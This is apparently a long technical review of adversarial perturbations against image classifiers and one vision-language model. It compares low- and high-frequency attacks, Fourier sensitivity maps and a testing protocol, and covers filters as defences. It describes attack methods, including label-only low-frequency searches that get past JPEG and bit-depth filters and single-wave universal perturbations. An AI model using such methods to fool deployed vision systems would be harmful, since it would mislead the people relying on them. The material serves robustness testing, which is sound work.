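People see patterns best at roughly two to five cycles per degree of visual angle, and are less sensitive to finer or much broader ones. On a 96-dpi monitor viewed from 57 cm, a 224-pixel picture spans about six degrees. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 19 cycles per degree, which is hard to see at low contrast. The ramp has less than 0.1 cycles per degree, and most people would take it for uneven lighting if they noticed it at all. The shortest waves in the r = 1/8 block have about 2.3 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive.

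Smooth perturbations with the same norm are not all equally visible. A six-term brightness field may be harder to see than pixel-wise noise with the same peak, while a block of a few thousand cosine waves is probably easier to see. Enlarging the picture or moving closer to the screen changes how visible a perturbation is, so a tester who reports visibility should also give the viewing conditions. Visibility also depends on the content of the picture, since foliage hides a pattern that would be obvious against a clear sky.

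### The same number of coefficients at different frequencies

Guo and colleagues found that low-frequency searches need fewer queries, but their restriction both reduced the number of coefficients and removed the high frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separated these two changes by keeping the same number of cosine coefficients from different parts of the spectrum.

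They used 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels and kept n² coefficients per colour channel, with n equal to 256, 128, 64 or 32. At n = 128, each restriction keeps about 18% of the coefficients. By the formulas in the paper, these are the waves that remain:

| Restriction | Waves kept at n = 128 |
|---|---|
| Low | Both indices among the lowest 128, so wavelengths of at least 4.7 pixels |
| Middle | Wavelength of 2.6 to 3.1 pixels in the finer direction |
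| High | Wavelength of 2.0 to 2.2 pixels in the finer direction |
| Random | Whole rows and columns of the coefficient grid, picked at random |

The attack was an iterative sign method with momentum. At each step, it set the excluded cosine coefficients to zero and computed the gradient through this filter. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, with one or ten steps, when any wrong label counted as success. It was 32/255, with ten steps, when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

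Sharma and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network (NASNet-Large), an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence altered the image before classifying it, for example with a learned denoiser or by random resizing. The researchers put these four image-altering steps in front of the same adversarially trained network, so they didn't test the original entries as a whole.

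Low frequencies did better than middle, high or random ones in every comparison. Against unrestricted noise the results were mixed:

| Test | Low frequencies compared with unrestricted noise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, with gradients | Worse |
| Adversarially trained network, with gradients, one step | Better |
| Same, ten steps, any wrong label | No better, but close |
| Same, ten steps, chosen label | Better |
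| Perturbation made on the adversarially trained network, then tested behind a filter | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, any wrong label | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, chosen label | Neither worked |
| Transfer between ordinary networks | No better |

Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the winning defence, the denoiser, as without it. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave similar results to the cosine filter.

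The random restriction is the important control because it has as many coefficients as the low-frequency one. It did worse, so a smaller search space doesn't explain the success of low frequencies. This result matches the prediction from the energy shares of random and low-frequency subspaces. However, Sharma and colleagues had access to gradients, so their test doesn't cover searches with limited queries. Shukla and colleagues tested that case in a label-only comparison, and Fourier waves again did better than random vectors.

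The comparison with unrestricted noise needs more care, because an unrestricted search can also choose low-frequency perturbations. When the low-frequency gradient attack did better on the adversarially trained network, the unrestricted search had therefore stopped too early. Sharma and colleagues similarly describe low-frequency perturbations as easier to find in a few steps. The transfer results don't have this problem, because a stronger attack on one network need not transfer better to another.

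Low-frequency perturbations worked about equally well on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but unrestricted noise worked much less well on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Adversarial training had made the networks more robust mostly outside the low frequencies, perhaps because it had seldom produced smooth perturbations for them to learn from.

The results don't show that the longest waves are best, because the experiment never isolates waves of, say, 5 to 20 pixels. The "middle" band is in the middle by number of coefficients, but most coefficients in a square grid belong to fine waves, so even the middle waves repeat about every three pixels in at least one direction.

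On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, low frequencies gave no advantage. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Waves kept per side | Coefficients | Made on the network itself | Made on another adversarially trained network | Made on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 3,072 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
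| 24 | 1,728 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 768 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 192 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 48 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

These rates evidently include the 12.9% of pictures that the network already got wrong, so perturbations from the ordinary network barely transferred at any size. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to CIFAR-10's small pictures, which have too few frequencies to choose from. Training may also explain the difference, because the ImageNet network learned from one-step perturbations, partly made on other networks, while the CIFAR-10 network learned from stronger multi-step ones. Testing one training method on both datasets would separate the two explanations.

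Sharma and colleagues could also see the low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 when n was 128 or less, although the objects remained easy to recognise. They describe unrestricted noise as imperceptible even at 32/255. They judged this by inspecting example pictures themselves, without a panel of viewers, but it is enough to show that the low-frequency attack's advantage came with more visible perturbations.

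### Transformers and vision-language models

All the networks in that study were convolutional. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, examined which frequencies make unrestricted perturbations effective against convolutional networks and against transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They removed the high frequencies from an adversarial picture, then gradually restored them.

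With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks did equally badly on adversarial and unaltered pictures. As higher frequencies were added back, accuracy on CIFAR-10 adversarial pictures rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so most of the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. Transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points in accuracy between adversarial and unaltered pictures at low frequencies, and adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap there. If this holds for larger pictures, restricting an attack to low frequencies should weaken it less on a transformer than it did on NASNet.

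*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) provides some evidence from ImageNet by comparing the average spectrum of gradient-based perturbations across models. The perturbations for an ordinary transformer relied less on high frequencies than those for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than those for an adversarially trained transformer. The paper scales each spectrum to the same maximum, so only their shapes are comparable.

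A direct test on a newer kind of model gave a different picture from Sharma and colleagues' results. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They used projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, either on all pixels or within a band of frequencies:

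| Attack | Success rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The success rate is presumably lower because a change can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The model initially answered only about 62% of such questions correctly.

Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable across the spectrum, and the table supports that, but it doesn't show which of the three attacks is strongest. The largest gap in success is 3.25 points, and with 400 questions the margin of error on a difference between two independent rates is about 5.5 points. The budget of 8/255 was also too large to separate the attacks, since all three changed nearly every answer. A test at 1/255 or 2/255 might have separated them.

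The paper also does not say that the two bands have the same number of coefficients. For instance, a circular cutoff at half the highest frequency along each axis would put about 20% of the frequencies in the low band and 80% in the high band. Because the attack clips each perturbation after restricting it to a band, some energy can leak out of that band, though the spectra in the paper suggest that the bands stayed mostly separate.

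When Wani and colleagues added random noise instead of searching, about half of the answers changed in every band. This looks odd beside a separate check of the same model on 100 pictures from another dataset, where Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of answers. The noise strengths may differ, but a run with no noise would show whether something else in the first experiment was changing answers.

In both the vision-language test and the 2019 study, low frequencies had no clear advantage over unrestricted noise on an undefended model. High frequencies did badly in the 2019 study but well in the 2026 vision-language test. The model, the task, the size of the bands and the generous budget could each explain this difference.

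### Pixel-wise noise also changes with the norm

Comparisons usually treat pixel-wise noise as a fixed baseline, but its shape depends on the norm that limits it. For a linear model and an ℓp budget with p above 1, the strongest perturbation, ignoring the limits at black and white, satisfies

$$\delta_i\propto\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

At p = 2, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. At p = 1.5, it is proportional to the square of the gradient, with the sign kept, so a few pixels dominate. As p grows, the exponent on the gradient's magnitude approaches zero and the pixels move by increasingly equal amounts, giving sign noise in the limit.

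Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect for p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine networks, both convolutional ones and transformers, on four datasets. Instead of fixing the size of the perturbation, they fixed its effect: for each p, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. They then measured how much each perturbation I changes under smoothing:

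$$T(I)=-\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,|C_\alpha(I)-I|\,d\alpha,$$

where $C_\alpha$ smooths the perturbation more strongly as α grows. A smooth pattern hardly changes, so its score is close to zero, the maximum. One version used a Gaussian blur and another a low-pass filter. A third measure checked how well each pixel's surroundings predict it.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity, which measures how concentrated the change is in a few pixels, peaked near 1.3 and fell steeply above 1.4. Duhme and colleagues therefore recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5 for perturbations that are both sparse and smooth. The best p was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

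As printed, though, all three measures depend on the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. Halving a perturbation halves the difference in the formula, so the pattern scores as smoother even though only its strength has changed. At p = 2 the attack minimizes the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which alone would raise the score. Dividing each perturbation by its ℓ2 norm first would remove the problem. The study also stops at p = 2, so it doesn't cover the ℓ∞ budgets used in most of the experiments here.

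Matching the attacks' success rates and comparing the perturbation sizes is still a useful alternative for basis families. It avoids the ceiling that hid any differences in the vision-language test.

### Polynomials against cosines

No published study appears to compare polynomial and cosine fields with the same number of coefficients. The X-ray study by Tian and colleagues compared polynomials only with pixel-wise attacks, and under different limits.

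The nearest thing is a comparison of sine and cosine waves from Shukla and colleagues' label-only tests on ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 20:

| Patterns | Coefficients | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine waves | 972 | 64.4% | 54 |
| Sine waves | 972 | 63.7% | 46 |
| Both | 864 | 66.7% | 55 |
| Random vectors | 972 | 33.3% | 48 |

With at most 1,000 photographs, each rate has a margin of error of about three points or more, so the three smooth families are practically tied. Polynomials might have similar rates when they and these families describe broad changes in lighting, because the fields are then nearly the same. With a few hundred coefficients, the rates could differ more, particularly for random draws, because polynomial fields are strongest in the corners.

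### A worked protocol

Suppose a tester wants to know whether smooth fields make a classifier of 224 × 224 images fail more often than other perturbations of the same size. The test uses 1,000 correctly classified photographs, plus another 100 for tuning.

1. **Families.** Use orthonormal polynomial terms with i + j ≤ D, cosine waves with j + k ≤ D, a random subspace, and all pixels. The shared triangle of indices gives the polynomials and cosines exactly the same number of coefficients.

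2. **Dimensions.** Take D = 2, 10 and 38. With three colour channels, m is 18, 198 and 2,340.

3. **Random control.** Draw a new subspace of dimension m for every photograph, as Godfrey and colleagues did, so that one lucky or unlucky draw can't decide the result. A cheap way is to pick m cosine waves at random from the full grid and multiply them all by one random pattern of +1s and −1s. The products are still orthonormal but look like noise.

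4. **Budgets.** Use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 3. Repeat both at half strength. If nearly every attack succeeds or fails on the tuning photographs, change the budgets before starting the main test.

5. **Queries.** Allow 1,000 per photograph for every family, including restarts and failed probes. Use the same search method throughout, and give each family the same number of tuning runs to find its step size. Then repeat the test with gradients, counting each gradient as two queries, as Scionis and colleagues do. The repeat shows whether a family lacks failures or merely hides them from a black-box search.

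6. **Final measurement.** Save each picture as an 8-bit file, query the model again, and measure both norms on the saved file.

7. **Visibility.** Show people the original and the altered picture side by side in random order, and ask which one someone has changed. Guessing gives 50%. Twenty people who each judge 50 pairs per family provide 1,000 answers, for a margin of error of about three points, or somewhat more because answers from one person tend to be alike. Ask them to name the object as well. Then adjust each family's strength until viewers are right 75% of the time, and compare success rates at that strength.

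8. **Confidence intervals.** Compare families photograph by photograph. If b photographs fail only under family A, and c only under family B, the difference in success rates over N photographs is (b − c)/N, with a 95% margin of about

$$\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

For example, suppose cosines succeed on 620 of 1,000 photographs and polynomials on 580, with only cosines succeeding on b = 120 and only polynomials on c = 80. The difference is 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Treating the two rates as independent would give a margin of 4.3 points, which is larger than the difference.

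Comparing two smooth families with the random control at three dimensions and under two norms requires twelve comparisons. If they were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 95% level would be 46%. The tester should choose one main comparison in advance or use stricter intervals for all twelve.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A smooth family beats the random subspace at the same m, under both norms | The kind of pattern matters, and the number of coefficients doesn't explain the result |
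| The random subspace beats all pixels | Probably none, since theory gives it no advantage; check the tuning of the pixel-wise search |
| A smooth family beats all pixels with 1,000 queries but not with gradients | Smooth failures are easier to find at this number of queries |
| A smooth family beats all pixels even with gradients | The pixel-wise search is too weak and needs more steps or restarts |
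| The order changes with the norm | A ranking for each norm, but no overall ranking |
| A smooth family wins at equal norm but loses at equal visibility | The model fails under smooth changes of that size, but they are no better hidden than pixel-wise noise |
| The interval for polynomials against cosines includes zero | The test found no difference; the width of the interval shows how large a difference it could have missed |

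## Mapping which patterns a model fails on

A success rate measures how often perturbations make a model fail, but fixing the failures also requires knowing what triggers them. A tester can identify the trigger if the failures are structured, meaning that they recur across images, belong to a pattern that a person can name, and vary regularly with the coefficients. For example, a classifier might mislabel 5% of photographs under a slight left–right tilt in brightness, 20% under a moderate tilt and 60% under a strong one. These failures meet all three conditions, so an engineer can act on them.

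Optimised pixel-wise noise rarely gives the tester a map of the patterns a model fails on. The search makes a new perturbation for every photograph, nobody can describe it in words, and its 150,528 values are too many to plot as the axes of a graph. A universal perturbation is the same across images, but the tester still has to work out afterwards what it contains.

A map with few axes can still miss the patterns a model fails on if the axes are poorly chosen. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried any information about the class. The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 28 inside a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 inside a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction. The distance was shorter in the random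 subspace than in the perpendicular one because a random subspace nearly always contains a little of the informative direction. All random subspaces therefore look about equally fragile, and a map drawn on random axes would show almost no differences.

### Plotting two coefficients at a time

To map failures over two coefficients, the tester runs the same photographs at every point of a grid and colours each point by its error rate. The quadratic brightness field has six coefficients and so 15 pairs. A 21 × 21 grid for each pair takes 6,615 settings in total, or 1.3 million queries with 200 photographs. A grid over all six coefficients would take 86 million settings. The pairwise plots miss failures that need three coefficients at once, so it helps to draw each plot twice, first with the other four coefficients at zero and then with them at the worst values found so far.

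In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) drew such maps for rendered 3D objects, with the two camera angles as axes. Turning a teapot slightly cut Inception v3's confidence in the right label from 100% to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. For some objects, the network had narrow regions of failure, which Hamdi and Ghanem call traps, inside a large region where it was confident and correct. A tester who checks only the extremes of each parameter would miss them.

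They also propose a method for more parameters that needs less computation. It starts at one setting and grows a box around it for as long as the model does well there. Each step evaluates only the corners of the boxes, 64 per box for six parameters, so the method can miss traps in the middle of a box, like those the maps revealed.

### The Fourier heat map

A picture has too many frequencies for a grid over their coefficients. Yin and colleagues instead test one Fourier wave at a time and use the frequencies themselves as the axes:

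1. Choose a set of images and a fixed ℓ2 norm.
2. Take the stripes with i cycles down the picture and j across, and scale them to that norm.
3. Add them to each colour channel of every image, with a random sign, and clip to the valid range.
4. Record the error rate in cell (i, j) of the map.
5. Repeat for every frequency.

Each frequency and its mirror image give the same stripes, so a 32 × 32 picture has only 514 distinct patterns. Testing them all on 1,000 images takes about half a million queries. The maps usually have the longest waves in the centre, as in those of Yin and colleagues, but Tsuzuku and Sato put the shortest waves there.

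The stripes had a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If these norms apply to each colour channel, as the formula implies, the stripes have peaks of about 45/255 and 25/255, far above the 8/255 common in pixel-wise tests. The ImageNet map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, so its finest waves have 31 cycles across the picture, out of a possible 112 for a 224-pixel picture.

On these maps, the normally trained networks were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. On ImageNet, some single waves cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and at a norm of 24 some cut it below 10%, though the objects were still recognisable. Training on images with Gaussian noise made the networks much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet maps don't include an adversarially trained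 network.

A second test on CIFAR-10 used random mixtures of waves instead of single waves. When the mixture contained only the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies, at a norm of 8, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high frequencies, it made more errors than either of them.

The maps predict some everyday failures and miss others. These are the percentage points of accuracy that each CIFAR-10 network lost, averaged over five levels of severity:

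| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (fine grain) | 28.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Lower contrast | 14.0 | 36.7 | 10.3 |
| Brightness | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Results on shot noise and fog match the maps, but results on brightness don't, even though a brightness change is close to the lowest frequency. The adversarially trained network also did well on lower contrast, which shrinks the differences already in the picture rather than adding a wave to it. Training a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog made it worse on real fog, so fog's effect depends on more than its frequencies.

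*Hold me tight!* reports that the perturbations produced during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lay almost entirely in the low frequencies, yet the distance to the decision boundary grew most along the high ones. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training protects a model against whatever frequencies it trained on. It also casts doubt on the idea that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to smooth perturbations because they never trained on any.

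Researchers still use the heat map. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trains an image model on coarse pictures first and detailed ones later. On the heat map, this model made fewer errors than the standard version over most of the range, especially near the centre, but more in a band between the middle and high frequencies. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares networks with most of their weights removed, and averages the damage over all the cells. This average loses most of the map's information about which frequencies a model fails on. The nine lowest frequencies make up less than 1% of a 32 × 32 map, so a model could fail on all of them and still have an excellent average.

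### A quicker map from gradients

White-box testers can get a similar picture from one gradient per image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, take the Fourier transform F of the pixel gradient and compute the share of its squared length at each distance k from the centre of the spectrum:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F(u,v)|^2}.$$

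This measure is the share of the gradient's energy in a ring of frequencies, excluding the uniform brightness shift, averaged over 1,000 images per dataset. Ordinary ImageNet networks responded to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 networks peaked at high frequencies, and networks for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, peaked at low ones. Adversarially trained networks peaked at low frequencies on all three datasets. Single-wave tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN broadly matched the gradient results.

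However, outer rings contain more frequencies (about 2πk at distance k), so a gradient with equal energy at every frequency would appear to peak near the outer edge. Ring size alone may explain part of the high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10. Dividing each ring's share by its number of frequencies would give the sensitivity to a typical single wave, which is what the heat map measures.

### Why single waves fool convolutional networks

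Stacked convolutions can amplify a single wave strongly, as Tsuzuku and Sato argued. The small size of the filters also explains why failures form regions instead of isolated cells. In one dimension, a symmetric filter with weights (b, a, b) multiplies a wave with k cycles over n pixels by

$$a+2b\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{n}\Big).$$

Going from 20 to 21 cycles on a 224-pixel picture changes this factor by less than 0.06 times b. One layer therefore treats neighbouring frequencies almost alike. Tsuzuku and Sato confirmed this by training single convolutional layers to respond to one chosen frequency; the layers also responded to its neighbours.

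Two controls support the explanation. Changing one pixel to its limit almost never altered a label. A network without convolutions, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, had no comparable sensitive regions on most datasets.

The single Fourier attack builds a universal perturbation from the map. It tries every frequency on a batch of images, picks the one that changes the most labels, and adds that wave to every image. The search uses only the labels the model returns. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the chosen wave changed 51–82% of labels on four networks, compared with 5–8% for random noise. On MNIST, it changed fewer than 1% of labels on three of the four networks.

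On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one frequency for all four networks. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed:

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| One wave, hard edges | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best ready-made universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
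| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| One wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

If the random noise was uniform within the budget, a wave with the same peak has an ℓ2 norm only about 22% larger, which is too little to explain a fourfold difference. Giving the wave hard edges increases its norm further, but clearly helped only on GoogLeNet. The pixel-wise universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did better than the wave on every network, but making them required a full gradient search on networks that the attacker could inspect. Their spectra were strongest at roughly the frequencies to which the networks were most sensitive, so in hindsight those perturbations had a nameable pattern too.

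The map also depends on the training data. *Hold me tight!* swapped the low and high frequencies in every image of MNIST and ImageNet and trained new networks on the altered images. The directions in which the decision boundary was close also swapped, though not exactly. The architecture can't explain this, because it hadn't changed. A tester therefore shouldn't reuse a map from one dataset on another, even for the same kind of network.

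### Two meanings of "low frequency"

Low-frequency blocks make searches more efficient, even though the heat maps show that ordinary networks are most robust against the lowest frequencies. These findings are compatible because "low" covers very different ranges in them. A cosine wave with index k has k/2 cycles across the picture, so the block of 28 waves per axis that Guo and colleagues recommend reaches 13.5 cycles. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a black-box attack, searches 56 waves per axis and also calls them low-frequency. They reach 27.5 cycles, which covers most of the ImageNet heat map.

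| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 picture | Finest wave, in cycles across | Success of the Carlini–Wagner method |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic field | Mostly 1 or less | Not tested |
| 7 waves per axis | 3 | 56% |
| 14 waves per axis | 6.5 | 95.5% |
| 28 waves per axis | 13.5 | 100% |
| 56 waves per axis | 27.5 | Not tested |

Success fell steeply when Guo and colleagues cut the block down towards the centre of the map, as the heat maps would lead us to expect. But fewer coefficients also make success harder, so this isn't a clean test of frequency. The lowest waves do no harm in a larger block, because the search can leave them near zero. The block is efficient because it drops the finest waves, and Sharma and colleagues found that an equal number of those did far worse.

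The boundary distances in *Hold me tight!* fit the same account. One of its ImageNet comparisons was between the 8 × 8 longest cosine waves, which have up to 3.5 cycles, and the 8 × 8 shortest, which have at least 108. The boundary was much closer for the longest waves. But the shortest waves lie far outside the heat map, and the longest include some with well over one cycle. Tsuzuku and Sato, whose maps cover the whole range, also found that the most sensitive ImageNet frequencies were in between. So ordinary ImageNet networks are probably most vulnerable to waves somewhere between a few cycles and a few dozen, and less vulnerable to longer or shorter ones.

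A quadratic field is almost entirely low-frequency. At least 92% of its squared length lies in the 3 × 3 lowest-frequency cosine waves, none of which has more than one cycle in either direction. We can therefore infer that an ordinarily trained model may pass a quadratic test easily and still fail on slightly finer patterns of the same size, and that the test is more likely to expose failures in models trained on noise. None of these studies tested polynomial fields, and the closest evidence is the CIFAR-10 test with the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies. However, the adversarially trained network in that study hardly reacted to brightness, so models may respond differently to the constant term than to the linear and quadratic terms.

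The inference doesn't extend to a degree-10 field, which reaches about five cycles, and more near the edges. It also doesn't cover fields that multiply the picture, because multiplication mixes the field's frequencies with the picture's own, so even a slow change in lighting alters the fine detail.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that transformers are more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than convolutional networks are. The difference held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes), and under four standard attacks.

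Chen and colleagues' main method removes high frequencies, which blurs the object along with the perturbation. When a network does badly on a heavily blurred picture, the cause could therefore be either the perturbation or the blurring of the object. A second experiment keeps the object sharp by combining the low frequencies of the perturbed picture with the high frequencies of the original, or the other way round. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation did most of the damage on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did the most on an adversarially trained one. These results agree with the heat maps, but the paper reports this second experiment only for convolutional networks.

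The result for transformers therefore rests on blurring, and other evidence conflicts with it. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer's gradient was concentrated at middle and high frequencies. Their measure exaggerates high frequencies, and the datasets differ, so the findings may be compatible. A heat map of the transformer under test would be more reliable than either generalisation.

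### Searching combinations for severe but faithful failures

Real pictures are often dark, blurred and grainy at once. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) searches for combinations of perturbations that cause many errors while leaving the input close to the original. Its image tests combined speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at one of six levels including "off", for a total of 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. The model was CaiT-S36, a vision transformer from 2021 with 86.7% accuracy on 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures.

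Each setting has one score for loss of accuracy and one for fidelity. The search looks for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on one score without being worse on the other. It starts with 110 random settings, mixes and mutates the best of them, and favours those with few neighbours on the front.

Arif and colleagues also ran all 1,296 settings, so they knew the true front. Under either of two measures of fidelity it had 27 settings, but of different kinds:

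| Perturbations combined | Front using SSIM | Front using KID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 12 | 7 |
| Three | 4 | 14 |
| Four | 2 | 2 |

SSIM compares the local structure of each picture with that of its original. KID compares the two sets of pictures as wholes, using features from another neural network, which may itself miss some differences. Which failures count as the "most realistic" therefore depends partly on the choice of metric, so it would help to have people look at the pictures on the front.

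On images, the search's recall of the front, averaged over the whole run and ten repeats, was 0.70 with SSIM, against 0.51 for random order and 0.56 for the next best method. On three text and code tasks, simpler searches often did as well or better. Across all four tasks, the search needed between 36% and 89% of the settings to recover the full front. Arif and colleagues tuned it on these same tasks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

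With only 1,296 settings, a tester may not need a search. Running every setting on 200 pictures shows the whole region of failure as well as its front. It takes about 260,000 queries, compared with 13 million for the full set of 10,000 pictures. The tester can then run the promising settings on the full set. A search becomes worthwhile with more perturbations or finer levels, since six perturbations at six levels give 46,656 settings.

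### Checking that a failing region is real

A search doesn't sample settings evenly, so a plot of the failures it found shows partly where the model fails and partly where the search looked. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) measured how well the kind of search that *TESTNAV* uses covers the failing regions. They tested a simulated parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. They located the failures with an even grid, then computed the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the search had found. The search covered the failing regions no better than random draws, and on the digits it did worse. Modifying the search to spread out more helped, but not enough to beat random draws.

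With two scores, the failures usually fill an area, while the Pareto front is only a curve along its edge. *TESTNAV* can therefore find the most severe failures at each level of fidelity, but it will probably miss many others. A grid or random draws are better for mapping all the failures, and the search is still useful for deciding where to look more closely.

Choosing the worst cell creates another artefact. Suppose that all 514 waves on a CIFAR-10 map cause errors on exactly 30% of images, and the tester measures each wave on a fresh batch of 100. The worst cell will show an error rate of about 44% by chance. The tester can avoid this by choosing the wave on one set of images and reporting its error rate on another.

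A single bad cell among good ones may not be a real weakness, because convolutional networks usually respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies. But it may still be a trap of the kind that Hamdi and Ghanem found. To check, one can retest that cell and its neighbours on new images and, for parameters that vary continuously, on a finer grid. A real trap will keep its place and shape.

The position of the stripes can matter too, especially near the centre of the map. For example, the object may fall in the bright or dark half of a wave with one cycle. Choosing the wave's sign at random tests two opposite positions, and shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle tests two more.

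Strong patterns also cause clipping. Stripes with peaks of 45/255 turn many pixels brighter than 210 white and many darker than 45 black, which adds other frequencies to the pattern. The Fourier transform of the difference between the saved image and the original shows how much of the change is still at the intended frequency.

Finally, the tester can shuffle the pattern's pixels, which keeps its size the same before clipping, and run the test again. If the shuffled version causes as many errors as the original, the errors come mostly from the amount of change, not from the pattern that the region on the map is named after.

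## Defending against both kinds of perturbation and retesting

Once a tester knows which patterns cause errors, the easiest defence to try is a filter in front of the model, because it doesn't require changing the model. If the filter isn't enough, the next steps are to vary the training images, train on perturbations found by a search, and look for a guarantee of robustness. Most of these defences help much more against one kind of perturbation than the other, and some make the model more vulnerable to the other kind.

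### Filtering the input

In 2018, Guo and colleagues put two filters in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked it using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One filter applied JPEG compression at quality 75, and the other reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, or eight levels. The attack used only the model's predicted labels and no knowledge of the filter.

The ordinary boundary attack, which takes pixel-wise steps, made no progress against either filter. With low-frequency steps, the attack reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. That corresponds to a typical change of 8/255 per pixel value and matches the limit for a successful attack. The filters slowed this attack, which needed a median of only 1,128 queries without them.

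The filters may have left some pixel-wise weaknesses even though the pixel-wise attack failed. As with 8-bit files, rounding can erase the small steps that a label-only search depends on. A tester who has gradients and can include the filter in the search might still find perturbations that work.

Smooth patterns survive for a simple reason. A linear filter F multiplies each wave in the picture by a fixed factor, so

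$$F(x+\delta)=F(x)+F(\delta).$$

A low-pass filter leaves long waves at full strength. If δ contains only those waves, F(δ) = δ and the whole perturbation reaches the model. Weakening the long waves too would also weaken the object's shape and shading, which consist largely of the same waves.

JPEG is nonlinear, but it changes long waves less than short ones. It rounds the cosine coefficients of each 8 × 8 square, using larger steps for finer waves. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, it rounds the average brightness of a square to about the nearest 1/255. The finest ripple disappears if its peaks are below about 6/255 and the picture has no such ripple of its own. A smooth field of 4/255 therefore passes through almost intact, while the finest ripple of the same height is removed.

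Reducing the bit depth works on pixel values rather than frequencies. With eight levels, adjacent levels are about 36/255 apart. If a smooth field brightens a textured area by 8/255, roughly 22% of the values there move up a level, so the area's average still rises by about 8/255. Pixel-wise noise either leaves each value at its original level or moves it a full level, which destroys much of the noise's fine pattern.

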